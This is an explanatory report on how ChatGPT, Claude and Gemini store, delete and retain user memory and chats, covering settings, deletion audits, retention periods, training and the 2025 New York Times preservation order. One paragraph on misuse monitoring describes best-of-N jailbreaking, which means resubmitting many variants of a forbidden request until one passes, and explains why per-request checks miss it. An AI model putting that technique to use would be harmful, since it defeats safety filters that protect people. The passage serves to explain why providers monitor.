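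Some ChatGPT accounts have two switches, "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, users can turn on both, neither, or saved memories alone. They can't use chat history alone, because turning off saved memories also turns off chat history. Using only saved memories suits people who want ChatGPT to rely on a short list they can check, without drawing on their past chats.

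Gemini's Memory setting controls whether it refers to stored chats and generates insights from them, while Keep Activity controls whether it stores new chats. With Memory off and Keep Activity on, Gemini still stores new chats and could presumably use them if the user later turned Memory on. Turning off either setting doesn't delete the instructions that a user has saved.

In August 2026, turning off Keep Activity also removed Gemini's access to Google Workspace and some other connected apps, though phone calls, messages and WhatsApp still worked on Android. Gemini Spark, a test feature that completes tasks using a remote browser and computer, required Keep Activity to be on. Turning the setting back on also restores Gemini's access to previously connected apps, so a user who only wants their chat history back may reconnect their email without intending to.

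### Administrators' switches

Companies that buy these assistants can set limits for all their staff. The owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account can turn memory off for the whole organization, and members then can't turn it on for themselves. Owners can't turn memory on for an individual member, and they can't view or edit a member's memories in the settings, though standard data exports include memory entries.

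Turning memory off for an organization stops Claude from using or saving memory but doesn't delete existing entries. Claude can use them again if an owner turns memory back on. Until then, members can't view or delete their entries in the settings.

Suppose an employee's memory includes detailed notes on a client, and the company turns memory off in November after a complaint. Claude stops using the notes, but they remain stored, and the employee can no longer delete them. If a new owner turns memory back on in February, Claude can use the notes again, unless they have already been deleted under a retention period set by the company. A company that wants the notes gone should ask members to delete them before it turns memory off.

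The organization's switch also doesn't affect Claude products that have their own memory, such as Claude Tag and Claude Science, and some projects keep using their project memory even when the switch is off. Anthropic logs an owner's changes to the organization's memory controls for Enterprise customers, but not members' edits to their own memories.

ChatGPT's controls for organizations are more detailed. Since 2024, Enterprise owners have been able to turn memory off for everyone. Administrators can now also allow memory by role, with a separate permission for the newer system that updates itself from past chats. A hospital could, for instance, let its office staff use saved memories without giving anyone the newer system. Turning memory off for a workspace also turns it off in every project. A parent or guardian can manage some memory settings for teenagers with linked accounts.

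### Project memory

Projects group related chats and files, and they can limit where the assistant uses a memory without turning memory off. OpenAI added project-only memory to ChatGPT in August 2025. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT release notes*, welcomed it as the feature he had most wanted. He had asked in May for finer control over which old conversations ChatGPT draws on.

With project-only memory, ChatGPT can use other chats in the same project but not the user's saved memories or conversations outside the project. It also can't use anything from the project in outside chats. A freelancer with two competing clients could create a project for each, and neither client's plans should influence ChatGPT's advice about the other.

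Since 14 August 2026, users have been able to change this setting on an existing project. When they switch a project to project-only memory, OpenAI removes that project's information from the memory ChatGPT uses elsewhere, which may take a few hours. Users have to set each project separately. They can't see a list of what a project remembers, so they have to delete a conversation or move it out of the project to stop ChatGPT from using it. ChatGPT Work, the mode that creates documents and carries out longer tasks, isn't available in these projects.

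The alternative, default memory, works differently depending on the plan. On personal and Business plans, ChatGPT can use outside conversations in the project and the project's conversations elsewhere, except where another project is set to project-only. On Enterprise and Edu plans, ChatGPT uses project chats only within the project, but it can still use the user's saved memories there.

Shared projects always use project-only memory, because otherwise one person's private memories might appear in a chat that their colleagues can read. The setting stays in place even if the owner later removes everyone else. Within the project, ChatGPT can use the chats, files and instructions that any member has added, so new members benefit from work done before they joined.

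Claude's projects are more open by default. Inside a project, Claude uses the project's own memory and the user's account memory, but not memory from other projects. It saves new information to the project and can refer to that information in chats outside projects if the user has memory on. To separate a project completely, the user has to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page.

Claude's default setting appears to let a fact move from one project to another, though Anthropic doesn't describe this happening. For example, Claude might mention a client's budget from project A in an ordinary chat, and the user might discuss it further there. Claude could then save the budget to account memory, which it reads in project B. Someone with a duty of confidentiality shouldn't rely on the default.

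Project limits protect confidentiality well, but they do little to limit the capability an assistant gains from accumulated memory. The most useful notes for a long task usually come from earlier work on the same task, and those are in the project. A team that works on one software system for a year in a project-only space may lose almost nothing useful if the assistant can't use the members' other chats.

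The table shows what each control blocked in its latest documented form, from August to December 2026 except where it gives an earlier date.

| Control | Can the assistant read existing memory? | Can the chat add to memory? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Personalized temporary chat | Yes | Not unless the user saves the chat |
| ChatGPT, Unpersonalized temporary chat | No | Not unless the user saves the chat |
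| ChatGPT, locked chat | Yes | Not until the user permanently unlocks it |
| ChatGPT, memory off | No | Not while memory is off, but possibly after the user turns it on again |
| ChatGPT, project-only memory | Only from the same project | Only for the same project |
| Claude, incognito chat | No, but it can use profile preferences | No |
| Claude, memory off for one chat | No | No, but Claude can find the chat by searching from other chats |
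| Claude, memory paused | No, but chat search has its own switch | No, even after the pause ends |
| Claude, project with "Use account memory" off | Only from the same project | Only for the same project |
| Claude, memory off for an organization | No, with some exceptions | No, with the same exceptions; old entries become usable again if an owner turns memory on |
| Gemini, temporary chat | Google's 2025 launch post doesn't specify | No |
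| Gemini, Memory off | Not from past chats; saved instructions are separate | Chats still go into the activity record if Keep Activity is on |
| Gemini, Keep Activity off | Some connected apps become unavailable | New chats stay out of the activity record that Memory uses |

### Sensitive topics

Some limits depend on the topic. When OpenAI first tested memory, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details such as health information unless the user explicitly asked it to.

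Under Anthropic's published rules, Claude doesn't by default save information about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. Users can allow it to do so in the settings, or from a notice that Claude shows the first time it declines to save such information. Claude then saves sensitive information from new conversations but not earlier ones, and shows a notice each time it does. If the user turns the setting off again, Claude removes the sensitive information it has saved.

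Under the default, someone with a chronic illness may have to explain their condition in every chat about diet or exercise. In an organization, an owner has to allow sensitive topics and each member then has to opt in.

Claude never saves certain information, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks it to. Claude's Personal Finance feature lets users link their financial accounts. Anthropic designed Claude so that once it has used those accounts in a chat, it doesn't save anything from that chat to memory or search the chat later.

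These rules cover memory, but for most sensitive subjects they may not cover search. Anthropic says Personal Finance chats are exempt from search, but doesn't mention an exemption for chats about health or religion. If a user tells Claude about a diagnosis in a regular chat, the memory list may not include a topic about it, but Claude might still find the conversation through search.

Google lets Gemini use sensitive information from past chats and suggests a temporary chat for anything the user doesn't want Gemini to remember. Users therefore have to recognize a sensitive subject before they start typing, which is difficult when a conversation about poor sleep gradually turns into one about depression.

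The categories Claude excludes from memory mostly concern a person's identity, health, beliefs, legal status and money. They would rarely cover a working script or a list of failed approaches, so Claude can still keep improving at a user's technical work.

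## What deletion removes and what can come back

Working notes of this kind stay in memory until somebody deletes them, and deleting them can take several steps. Suppose a user has taught an assistant how to prepare a monthly sales report: remove duplicate orders, convert currencies at the month-end rate, then check the total against the ledger. A year later the user changes jobs and wants the method deleted because it belongs to the old employer.

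By then the method may be stored in six places. The user explained it in a chat in March. The assistant stored it as a saved memory, and a background process added it to a derived summary. The user then set up a project for the report, uploaded a checklist, and received an email listing the same steps in a mailbox the assistant can read. The assistant can follow the method from any one of these copies if the software puts that copy in the prompt.

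The table gives the action that removes each copy, based mainly on the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Where the method sits | ChatGPT, late October 2026 | Claude, late November 2026 | Gemini, August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat | Delete the chat | Delete the chat | Delete the chat |
| Saved memory | Delete the item, or ask ChatGPT to forget it | Delete or edit the topic, or ask Claude to forget it | Delete the instruction |
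| Derived summary | Delete the item from the summary, and delete its sources | Same as for a saved memory, because Claude keeps both as topics | Delete the chat, or edit the Memory summary where Google offers it |
| Project | Delete the chat or move it out of the project | Delete the project, or reset all memory | Remove the file from Gemini Notebook, which stores notebook sources separately |
| Uploaded file | Delete it from the Library | Remove it from the project, or delete the chat that contains it | Delete the activity that contains it |
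| Connected app | Disconnect the app, and delete chats that used its content | Delete any topic and chat that used its content | Delete the item in the app, and every chat that repeats it |

### Deleting the chat

Deleting a chat has different effects in the three products. If the user deletes the March chat in ChatGPT, a saved memory made from it stays. Claude's topics also remain after the user deletes the chat they came from. But Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalization. Deleting the chat does not remove instructions, so the method would remain in Gemini if the user had explicitly asked Gemini to save it.

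The older version of Claude's memory works more like Gemini's and drops a deleted conversation from its synthesis within 24 hours. In the newer version, users who are used to clearing Claude's memory by deleting chats have to delete the topics too.

Deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT leaves the information in the chat where the user first shared it, so OpenAI tells users to delete both. Archiving the chat is not enough, because OpenAI includes archived chats among the places to clear. Users can restore an archived chat but not a deleted one, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

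### The case for separate controls

When it launched memory in 2024, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memories evolve with use and "aren't linked to specific conversations". This is a reasonable argument for separate controls for chats and memories. The note about the sales report might combine the explanation from March, a correction from April and a shortcut from June. If the user deletes the April chat, it isn't obvious whether the software should delete the whole note, undo the correction or leave the note alone. Separate controls also let people delete old chats without losing a preference they still want.

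Google presents its separate controls as a way to give users choice. Users can connect apps, manage the use of past chats and write instructions, each independently. For example, someone may want vegetarian recipes every time without letting Gemini read their email.

These are good reasons to let users delete a chat and a memory separately, but not to make them do so. ChatGPT and Claude could add an option that deletes a chat along with whatever the assistant remembered from it. Claude's older version did roughly this every day.

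### "Don't mention this again"

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option suppresses a piece of information but does not delete the chat, file or email it came from. Telling ChatGPT in a chat not to use the information does not delete the source either.

Deletion is meant to bring P(kept) to zero in the formula P(written) × P(kept) × P(selected) × P(applied). Suppression lowers either P(selected) or P(applied), and OpenAI doesn't specify which. Suppression is enough for someone who is tired of reminders about an ex-partner, but it wouldn't be for the sales method, since ChatGPT might stop naming the method and still check every total against the ledger.

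Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, compared deleting records from a model's stored memory with instructing the model to forget them. The tests used Gemma 3, a language model with public weights. Ramesh added a component that tracked which rows of the stored memory belonged to each exchange, so that a deletion request could exclude exactly those rows. With this method, the four-billion-parameter version disclosed fewer deleted answers than when it was only instructed to forget, but an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the record. An exchange can influence the rows around it, and those rows remain after its own are deleted. The experiment was small, and only six of the eight records passed the initial checks.

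### How deleted memory grows back

ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" option deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and switches memory off, but it leaves past chats in place. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may draw new memories from those chats, so a deleted memory could return months later even if the user never mentioned it again. Turning off "Reference chat history" carries the same risk, because OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion but keeps the chats themselves.

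A working method is more likely to grow back than a private fact, because people use it over and over. Someone might mention a diagnosis once, but every monthly report restates the steps. If k chats contain the method, and the background process has a probability p of picking it up from each one, then the chance that it returns is

P(return) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10% and there are twelve monthly chats, the chance is 72%. Deleting only the original chat from March lowers it to 69%. The 10% is invented, and real chats would not be independent, but the example shows why deleting "the chat where I said it" has so little effect when the information is about something the user does every month.

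Pausing Claude's memory keeps the sales method in storage, while a reset deletes everything in memory, including the sales method. Users can delete individual topics only while memory is on, so someone who paused it as a precaution would have to turn it back on to delete just the sales method.

Old chats appear to remain searchable after a reset. Anthropic lists only memories and project memories as deleted by a reset, and chat search has its own switch. For the older version, Anthropic says a reset also hides the user's monthly recap, which Claude builds from chat history. Hiding the recap would make little sense if the reset had deleted the chats.

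A paying user with chat search on could reset Claude's memory, turn memory back on, and ask for the sales report "the way we did it in March". Claude could then find the old chat, follow the same steps and save them as a new topic. The free plan has no chat search, so a reset removes more of what Claude can use. Claude has to search old chats to recover deleted memories, while ChatGPT can rebuild them in the background.

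In Gemini, deleted information can also come back through connected apps. If Gemini remembered something from an app, Google tells users to also delete all chats that contain it. Disconnecting a mailbox doesn't remove what Gemini already copied from it into a chat.

### Deleting the method step by step

To remove the sales method from ChatGPT, the user could work through its sources first and the memory last:

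1. Find every regular, archived and project chat that contains the method, including those where ChatGPT only applied it, and delete them.
2. Delete the checklist from the Library, and delete the email or disconnect the mailbox.
3. Remove the method from custom instructions, if it is there.
4. Delete the saved memory, and remove the method from the memory summary.
5. Some time later, open a new chat and ask for a sales report without describing the steps.

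OpenAI names most of these places but doesn't prescribe an order. Starting with the sources makes sense because it leaves the background process nothing to rebuild the memory from. In the last step, it's better not to type out the method when checking whether ChatGPT still has it, because that chat would become a new source.

The same order works for Claude and Gemini. Step 4 covers topics and project memory in Claude, and saved instructions in Gemini. However, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, people with a Google work or school account can't delete their chats because their administrator controls the activity record. The departing employee in this example may well have such an account.

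Deleting a year of chats also deletes everything else in them. Many users would probably remove only the saved memory, and the assistant would keep most of what it needs to prepare the report.

### What users know to delete

People can only delete what they know about, and ChatGPT had saved, without being asked, nearly all the memories that Dash studied. About a third of the participants had health information in memory, despite OpenAI's policy against storing it unprompted. The one-third figure is approximate because Dash labeled the personal data with a language model whose labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. Some entries would be hard to anticipate, such as the one ChatGPT saved when a participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", which recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

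*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how often a user's passing remark ended up in the memory notes of five models that wrote their own. The user made the remark, which was about anxiety, numbers or forms, during an everyday chat on something else, such as organizing a garage. Depending on the model, the notes mentioned the subject of the remark in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% after the same chat without the remark.

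The remark had much less influence on later answers, so models seem to write down far more than they later use. Compared with the same chat without the remark, DeepSeek left out information the user needed for a decision 8 percentage points more often, and Haiku 4 points more often. The increase was not significant for the other three models.

Finding a particular entry in ChatGPT has also become harder. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of health information in ChatGPT logs, noted that by September the memory summary had replaced the list of entries as the default view.

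In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people in the United States about times they had wanted an assistant to forget something. They sorted the 179 reported incidents into 15 categories, some of which, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, go beyond the usual lists of sensitive data. Many respondents had needed to share the information to get help and became uneasy about it afterwards, when it was too late to open a temporary chat. The survey accepted only people who had already wanted something forgotten, so it can't show how common the wish is.

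Xu and colleagues also built a tool called FENCE. Users choose categories once, and the tool then keeps conversations in those categories out of memory, though the assistant can still use the information in the current chat. In a comparison with after-the-fact deletion, 15 participants found FENCE more usable and trustworthy, and better understood what the assistant would remember. The sample was small and the researchers were testing their own design, but setting a rule in advance avoids the need to search for copies later.

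Earlier research reviewed in the same paper found that people often misunderstand what deleting data does. Interviews suggest that their assumptions vary a lot. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of AI companion users, one participant was sure that the provider keeps a copy, while others felt in control because they could remove memories from the app.

People may also rarely want to delete a working method. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) were generally happy for an assistant to remember non-sensitive information useful for later tasks, and focused on keeping private matters out of its memory.

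### What audits found after deletion

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) report the broadest test of deletion in commercial products. In June and July 2026, they gave five assistants on free plans the details of two invented people, each with 83 attributes such as a medical condition, a job or a family event. They chose unusual values so that the assistants would be unlikely to answer correctly from general knowledge. In one version the details came up in ordinary requests, and in the other the user pasted in text that contained cues such as "remember".

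The researchers then deleted the chats and asked about each attribute directly. Next they deleted the memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows how often four of the assistants gave the right detail.

| Assistant | Ordinary requests, chats deleted | Ordinary requests, chats and memory deleted | Pasted text, chats deleted | Pasted text, chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
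| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |

The fifth assistant, the companion app Replika, still gave 13.4% of the details after full deletion in the first version and 17.8% in the second.

ChatGPT had the most worrying result of the three main products. After ordinary requests, deleting its memory removed only about a quarter of what it could still disclose once the chats were gone. It later revealed, for example, that one invented user had ulcerative colitis.

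One possible reason is that Jarin and colleagues used the "delete all" control for saved memories just as OpenAI was moving accounts to the new dreaming system, so the control may not have removed derived memory. Deletion may also have taken longer than 48 hours, since OpenAI allows up to 30 days for some of it.

The researchers couldn't find Gemini's option to delete all memories, so they deleted its activity record instead, which would leave any saved instructions in place. If Gemini had treated the cues in the pasted text as instructions, this could explain why it still gave 7.9% of those details and none of the others.

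The audit reports no control account that had never received the details, so some of the correct answers could be guesses. Ulcerative colitis would be hard to guess, but whether someone lives with a partner would not. If g is the chance of guessing right and L is the measured rate, the share that the assistant really retained is

r = (L − g) / (1 − g)

A guessing rate of 10%, for instance, would reduce ChatGPT's 26.7% to about 19%. Copilot's drop from 23.8% in one version to 1.9% in the other suggests that the results depend heavily on the test's details. The test used only two invented people, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, though the large gap between ChatGPT and Claude should probably be taken seriously.

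In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested deletion in an artificial memory system built around small open models. They gave a model an invented code, let the system add it to a summary, and then deleted the original record. As a control, they used a matched copy of the system that never received the code. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single question recovered the deleted code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar wording. The controls never produced the code, which rules out guessing. Its survival isn't surprising, because the summaries copied the records word for word.

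Even when the memory held only the separate parts of a code and a rule for combining them, three models rebuilt the whole code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, they never rebuilt the whole code, but they still disclosed the other parts. A working method may be harder to erase than a code, because a model can fill some gaps from general knowledge. If the user deletes the note about removing duplicate orders, a good model may well suggest that step anyway.

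Saleh and colleagues also found that deleted information can become easier to recall if the system saves a recovered answer as a new memory. In the 76 cases where Qwen had recovered a code, it recalled the code in a fresh session 64 times without saving the answer and all 76 times after saving it. The other two models showed little or no consistent gain. If an assistant saves memories automatically, asking whether it still remembers something could therefore undo part of the deletion.

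An audit can also miss information that is still there. In one of the tests, two models officially scored zero because the scoring program didn't read the part of the reply where they had put the code. The code appeared in 77 of 104 replies from one model and 78 of 104 from the other.

Deleting every summary based on the deleted record, and rebuilding it from the remaining records, reduced recovery to zero. This worked because the system had a complete list of which records went into each summary. A commercial assistant would need a similar list for every note it derives from a user's chats. OpenAI said in 2024 that memories weren't linked to specific conversations, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't have such a list when its memory feature launched.

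## Retention periods and the copies that outlast deletion

Even if the departing employee deletes the sales method from every place where the assistant could find it, the provider still has it for a while. ChatGPT removes a deleted chat from the user's account immediately, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows up to 30 days for permanent deletion from its systems. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same limit for Claude's individual plans. Google aims to remove deleted Gemini activity from view immediately, then starts a longer process of clearing it from storage.

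These leftover copies matter for privacy, but the assistant can't use them to prepare next month's report. It may be able to use chats that the user hasn't deleted for as long as they stay in the history, so a time limit on those chats can reduce what it has to work with.

| Data | How long the provider keeps it | Who can use it in that time | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, regular or archived chat | Until the user deletes it or a workspace's limit expires | The assistant, if memory settings allow | OpenAI, late 2026 |
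| ChatGPT, deleted chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Only OpenAI | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days | The assistant during the chat, then only OpenAI | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| ChatGPT, log of a deleted saved memory | Up to 30 days | Only OpenAI | OpenAI, late October 2026 |
| Claude, deleted chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Only Anthropic | Anthropic, late 2026 |
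| Claude, incognito chat | 30 days, or longer if an Enterprise customer chooses | The assistant during the chat, then Anthropic and, on company plans, the customer | Anthropic, late 2026 |
| Claude, training copy of a chat, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details | Only Anthropic | Anthropic, late 2026 |
| Claude, chat flagged for breaking the usage rules | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for its safety scores | Only Anthropic, once the user deletes the chat | Anthropic, late 2026 |
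| Gemini, stored chat | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | The assistant, if memory settings allow | Google, August 2026 |
| Gemini, temporary chat or any chat with Keep Activity off | 72 hours | The assistant for 24 hours, then only Google | Google, August 2026 |
| Gemini, copy of a chat that a human has reviewed | Up to 3 years | Only Google and its contractors | Google, August 2026 |

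Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, while OpenAI and Anthropic allow 30 days. OpenAI says it keeps these chats for safety. Google also cites safety, along with answering the user and recovering from a possible system failure.

### Copies that reviewers and employers can read

Human reviewers, including contractors, read some Gemini chats to judge the replies and suggest better ones. Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before sending it to a contractor. If the user later deletes the original, the reviewed copy remains because Google no longer connects it to that account. OpenAI similarly exempts chats from its 30-day deletion period if it has already removed identifying details and separated them from the account.

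Removing the account name helps hide the user from the reviewer, but it also takes away the user's ability to delete the copy. The text of the chat might still identify them, for example if they ask about a sales report and mention their employer, city and job title. Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

Sending feedback can also extend a short retention period. If a Gemini user has Keep Activity off and reports a bad answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and any data from connected apps, even if the complaint is about one sentence. Google may keep what it reviews for up to three years. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

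OpenAI allows only authorized staff and contractors to access user content. They may read it to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve models if the user hasn't opted out. OpenAI says it logs every access.

On company accounts, the employer may also have a copy. OpenAI makes temporary chats available to eligible Enterprise customers through a compliance interface for 30 days, even if the customer has set a different retention period for other chats. When employees run Cowork or Claude Code locally, the transcripts remain available through Anthropic's compliance interface for six years unless the company has set a shorter period, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

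A custom GPT can send parts of a temporary chat to another company's service. That service follows its own privacy policy and may keep the data for more than 30 days.

### Copies kept to detect misuse

Deleting data quickly can make misuse harder to notice. In a best-of-N jailbreak, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. A safety system that checks each request separately and then discards it may never detect the pattern.

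Anthropic used this argument to restrict zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't keep a business customer's prompts or replies after processing them. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that from 9 June 2026 the company would keep prompts and replies for its most capable models for 30 days, including those from customers who previously had zero retention. Individual plans didn't change because Anthropic already kept their chats. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained text. Approved reviewers can open it only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

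Companies with sensitive data objected to Anthropic's retention requirement. On 2 September, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was retreating. The headline overstates the change. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave a 30-day minimum as the default, although eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic was also introducing a system to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

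OpenAI described a different approach in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems would look for patterns across related interactions, while the text stayed on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff would see the type and severity of a suspected problem, but not the conversation. This should protect privacy better, but staff would need the customer to share the text to check whether an alert was right.

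A provider can set one retention period for the logs it monitors and another for the notes its assistant draws on. A company worried about dangerous uses of memory could erase the assistant's notes after a week and still keep logs for a month. Deleting the logs that early too would weaken monitoring, while keeping the notes for the full month would give the assistant more past material to use.

### Training on chats

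All three companies train models on some users' chats, but their opt-outs work differently. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information for training when "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Users can turn this setting off and keep memory on. OpenAI excludes temporary chats from training unless the user saves them, and by default it excludes accounts on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans.

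Google can use stored Gemini chats to train its models when Keep Activity is on, which is the default for adults. If a user turns it off, Google doesn't train on new chats unless the user sends feedback, but Gemini also stops storing them and loses access to Gmail and other apps. A user who wants Memory to draw on new chats therefore seems to have to let Google train on them. Google applies the same rule to memory imported from other assistants, so someone who opted out of training at Anthropic could undo part of that choice by moving their memory to Gemini.

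Anthropic introduced its current choice about whether to allow training on user data in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). It extended retention to five years for users who agreed and kept the existing 30-day rule for everyone else. Existing users on individual plans had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic argued that the data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning and help it detect scams and abuse.

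As of late 2026, Anthropic can still keep chats and coding sessions in its training systems for up to five years, with identifying details removed, if the user allows training. This applies only to chats the user starts or resumes after turning the setting on, and never to incognito chats. For other users, the 30-day limit on keeping a chat starts when they delete it, so undeleted chats can stay in a user's history for years whether or not the user allows training.

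If a user turns training off, Anthropic won't use their old or new chats in future training. Deleting a single chat excludes that chat in the same way. Neither step removes the data from models Anthropic has already trained or from training runs in progress. Suppose a user describes the sales method in January and deletes the chat in March. A training run that began in February and includes the chat will keep it, but a run that begins in April will leave it out. Anthropic doesn't specify whether deletion also erases the de-identified copy or only excludes it from later runs.

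Deletion can't reverse training because of how training changes the weights. It proceeds in a very large number of small steps, each of which adjusts the weights so that the model predicts some batch of text slightly better. In simplified form,

W(t+1) = W(t) − η g(W(t), x(t))

where W(t) is the weights before step t, x(t) is the batch of text, g is the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

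Suppose the January chat is in batch 500. Step 500 changes the weights slightly, and every later step builds on those changed weights, so the later adjustments are slightly different too. Erasing the chat from storage doesn't change the finished weights. Even if engineers subtracted the adjustment from step 500, the chat's influence on the later steps would remain. They could remove it completely by retraining without the chat from a copy of the weights saved before step 500, but doing this for every deletion would be extremely expensive.

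Training on many chats about the same kind of work could noticeably improve a model at that work, even if training on a single chat wouldn't, and no memory control would remove the improvement. In terms of P(W, s), some of what users taught their assistants would have moved from s, which users can delete, into W, which everyone shares.

### The New York Times and the 2025 preservation order

A court can suspend a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers later joined (Stanciuc, 2026, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how it had used their articles. OpenAI was regularly deleting some of those logs, mostly because users or its own policies required it.

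In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve all the logs. Wang asked instead whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to what it called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited privacy laws around the world.

By May, OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would set the data aside without an order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that it was deleting a significant number of conversations. A 13 May order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, expressly including those that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete.

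OpenAI asked for reconsideration, and Wang denied the request later that month. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that, at a hearing on 27 May, Wang assured OpenAI that the user data wouldn't become public and that the order was "not forever".

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own products. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also didn't affect developers with zero data retention, because OpenAI never stored their text. OpenAI called the demand an overreach, based on speculation that the deleted chats might contain something useful.

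District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, infringing chats would be underrepresented in the surviving logs. For example, if 1% of all chats infringe copyright, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest, infringing chats would make up about 0.56% of what remains. Still, most people who delete a chat presumably have other reasons, and the order required OpenAI to keep their data too.

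By agreement between the two sides, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), issued on 9 October, ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the requests were made.

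OpenAI wrote on 22 October 2025 that it still held some user data from April to September 2025. It kept this data in separate storage, which a small legal and security team could access only to meet legal obligations. The data starts in April, presumably because chats that users deleted in mid-April could still be waiting for final deletion when Wang signed the order on 13 May. An American who deleted a chat in June, expecting it to be gone by July, may have had a copy in that storage months later.

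The publishers also obtained chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. On 5 January 2026, the court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million logs without identifying details, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The law firm Anderson Kill says those logs ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. The sample therefore did not include the chats preserved under the May order. In March, Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

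On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly making billions of ChatGPT conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Stanciuc noted that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

While the order was in force, deleting a chat protected users' privacy much less than OpenAI had led them to expect, though ChatGPT couldn't use the preserved logs in its replies.

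### Erasure rights

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. There are exceptions, including for data needed in legal claims. In the ChatGPT case, an American court's order to preserve evidence took priority over deletion for more than four months, even for users in Europe. When asked whether this violated the GDPR, OpenAI said publicly that it had to follow the law while it challenged the order. The October agreement then released data from European, Swiss and British users from the preservation requirement, but not data from users elsewhere.

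Both court orders concerned "output log data", meaning records of conversations, and didn't separately address the saved memories or summaries that ChatGPT builds from them. A judge who orders a company to erase someone's data from an assistant would have to decide whether the order covers the chat, the notes derived from it, any copy kept by reviewers, and any model trained on it.

The legal basis can differ between these copies. For users covered by EU or UK law, Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory, and they can withdraw that consent at any time. For improving its models, Google relies on "legitimate interests", so a user who wants to stop that use has to object and may have to justify the objection. Withdrawing consent for Memory could therefore leave the same chats available for training.

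Copies with identifying details removed are harder to classify under the GDPR, which doesn't apply to truly anonymous information. Removing an account name doesn't make a chat anonymous if its contents still identify the person. A training copy kept for five years or a reviewed copy kept for three might or might not be covered, depending on what the user wrote.

### How the expiry clock works

Manual deletion requires a long search for copies, which automatic expiry avoids. How much automatic expiry removes depends on the length of the retention period and the event that starts it.

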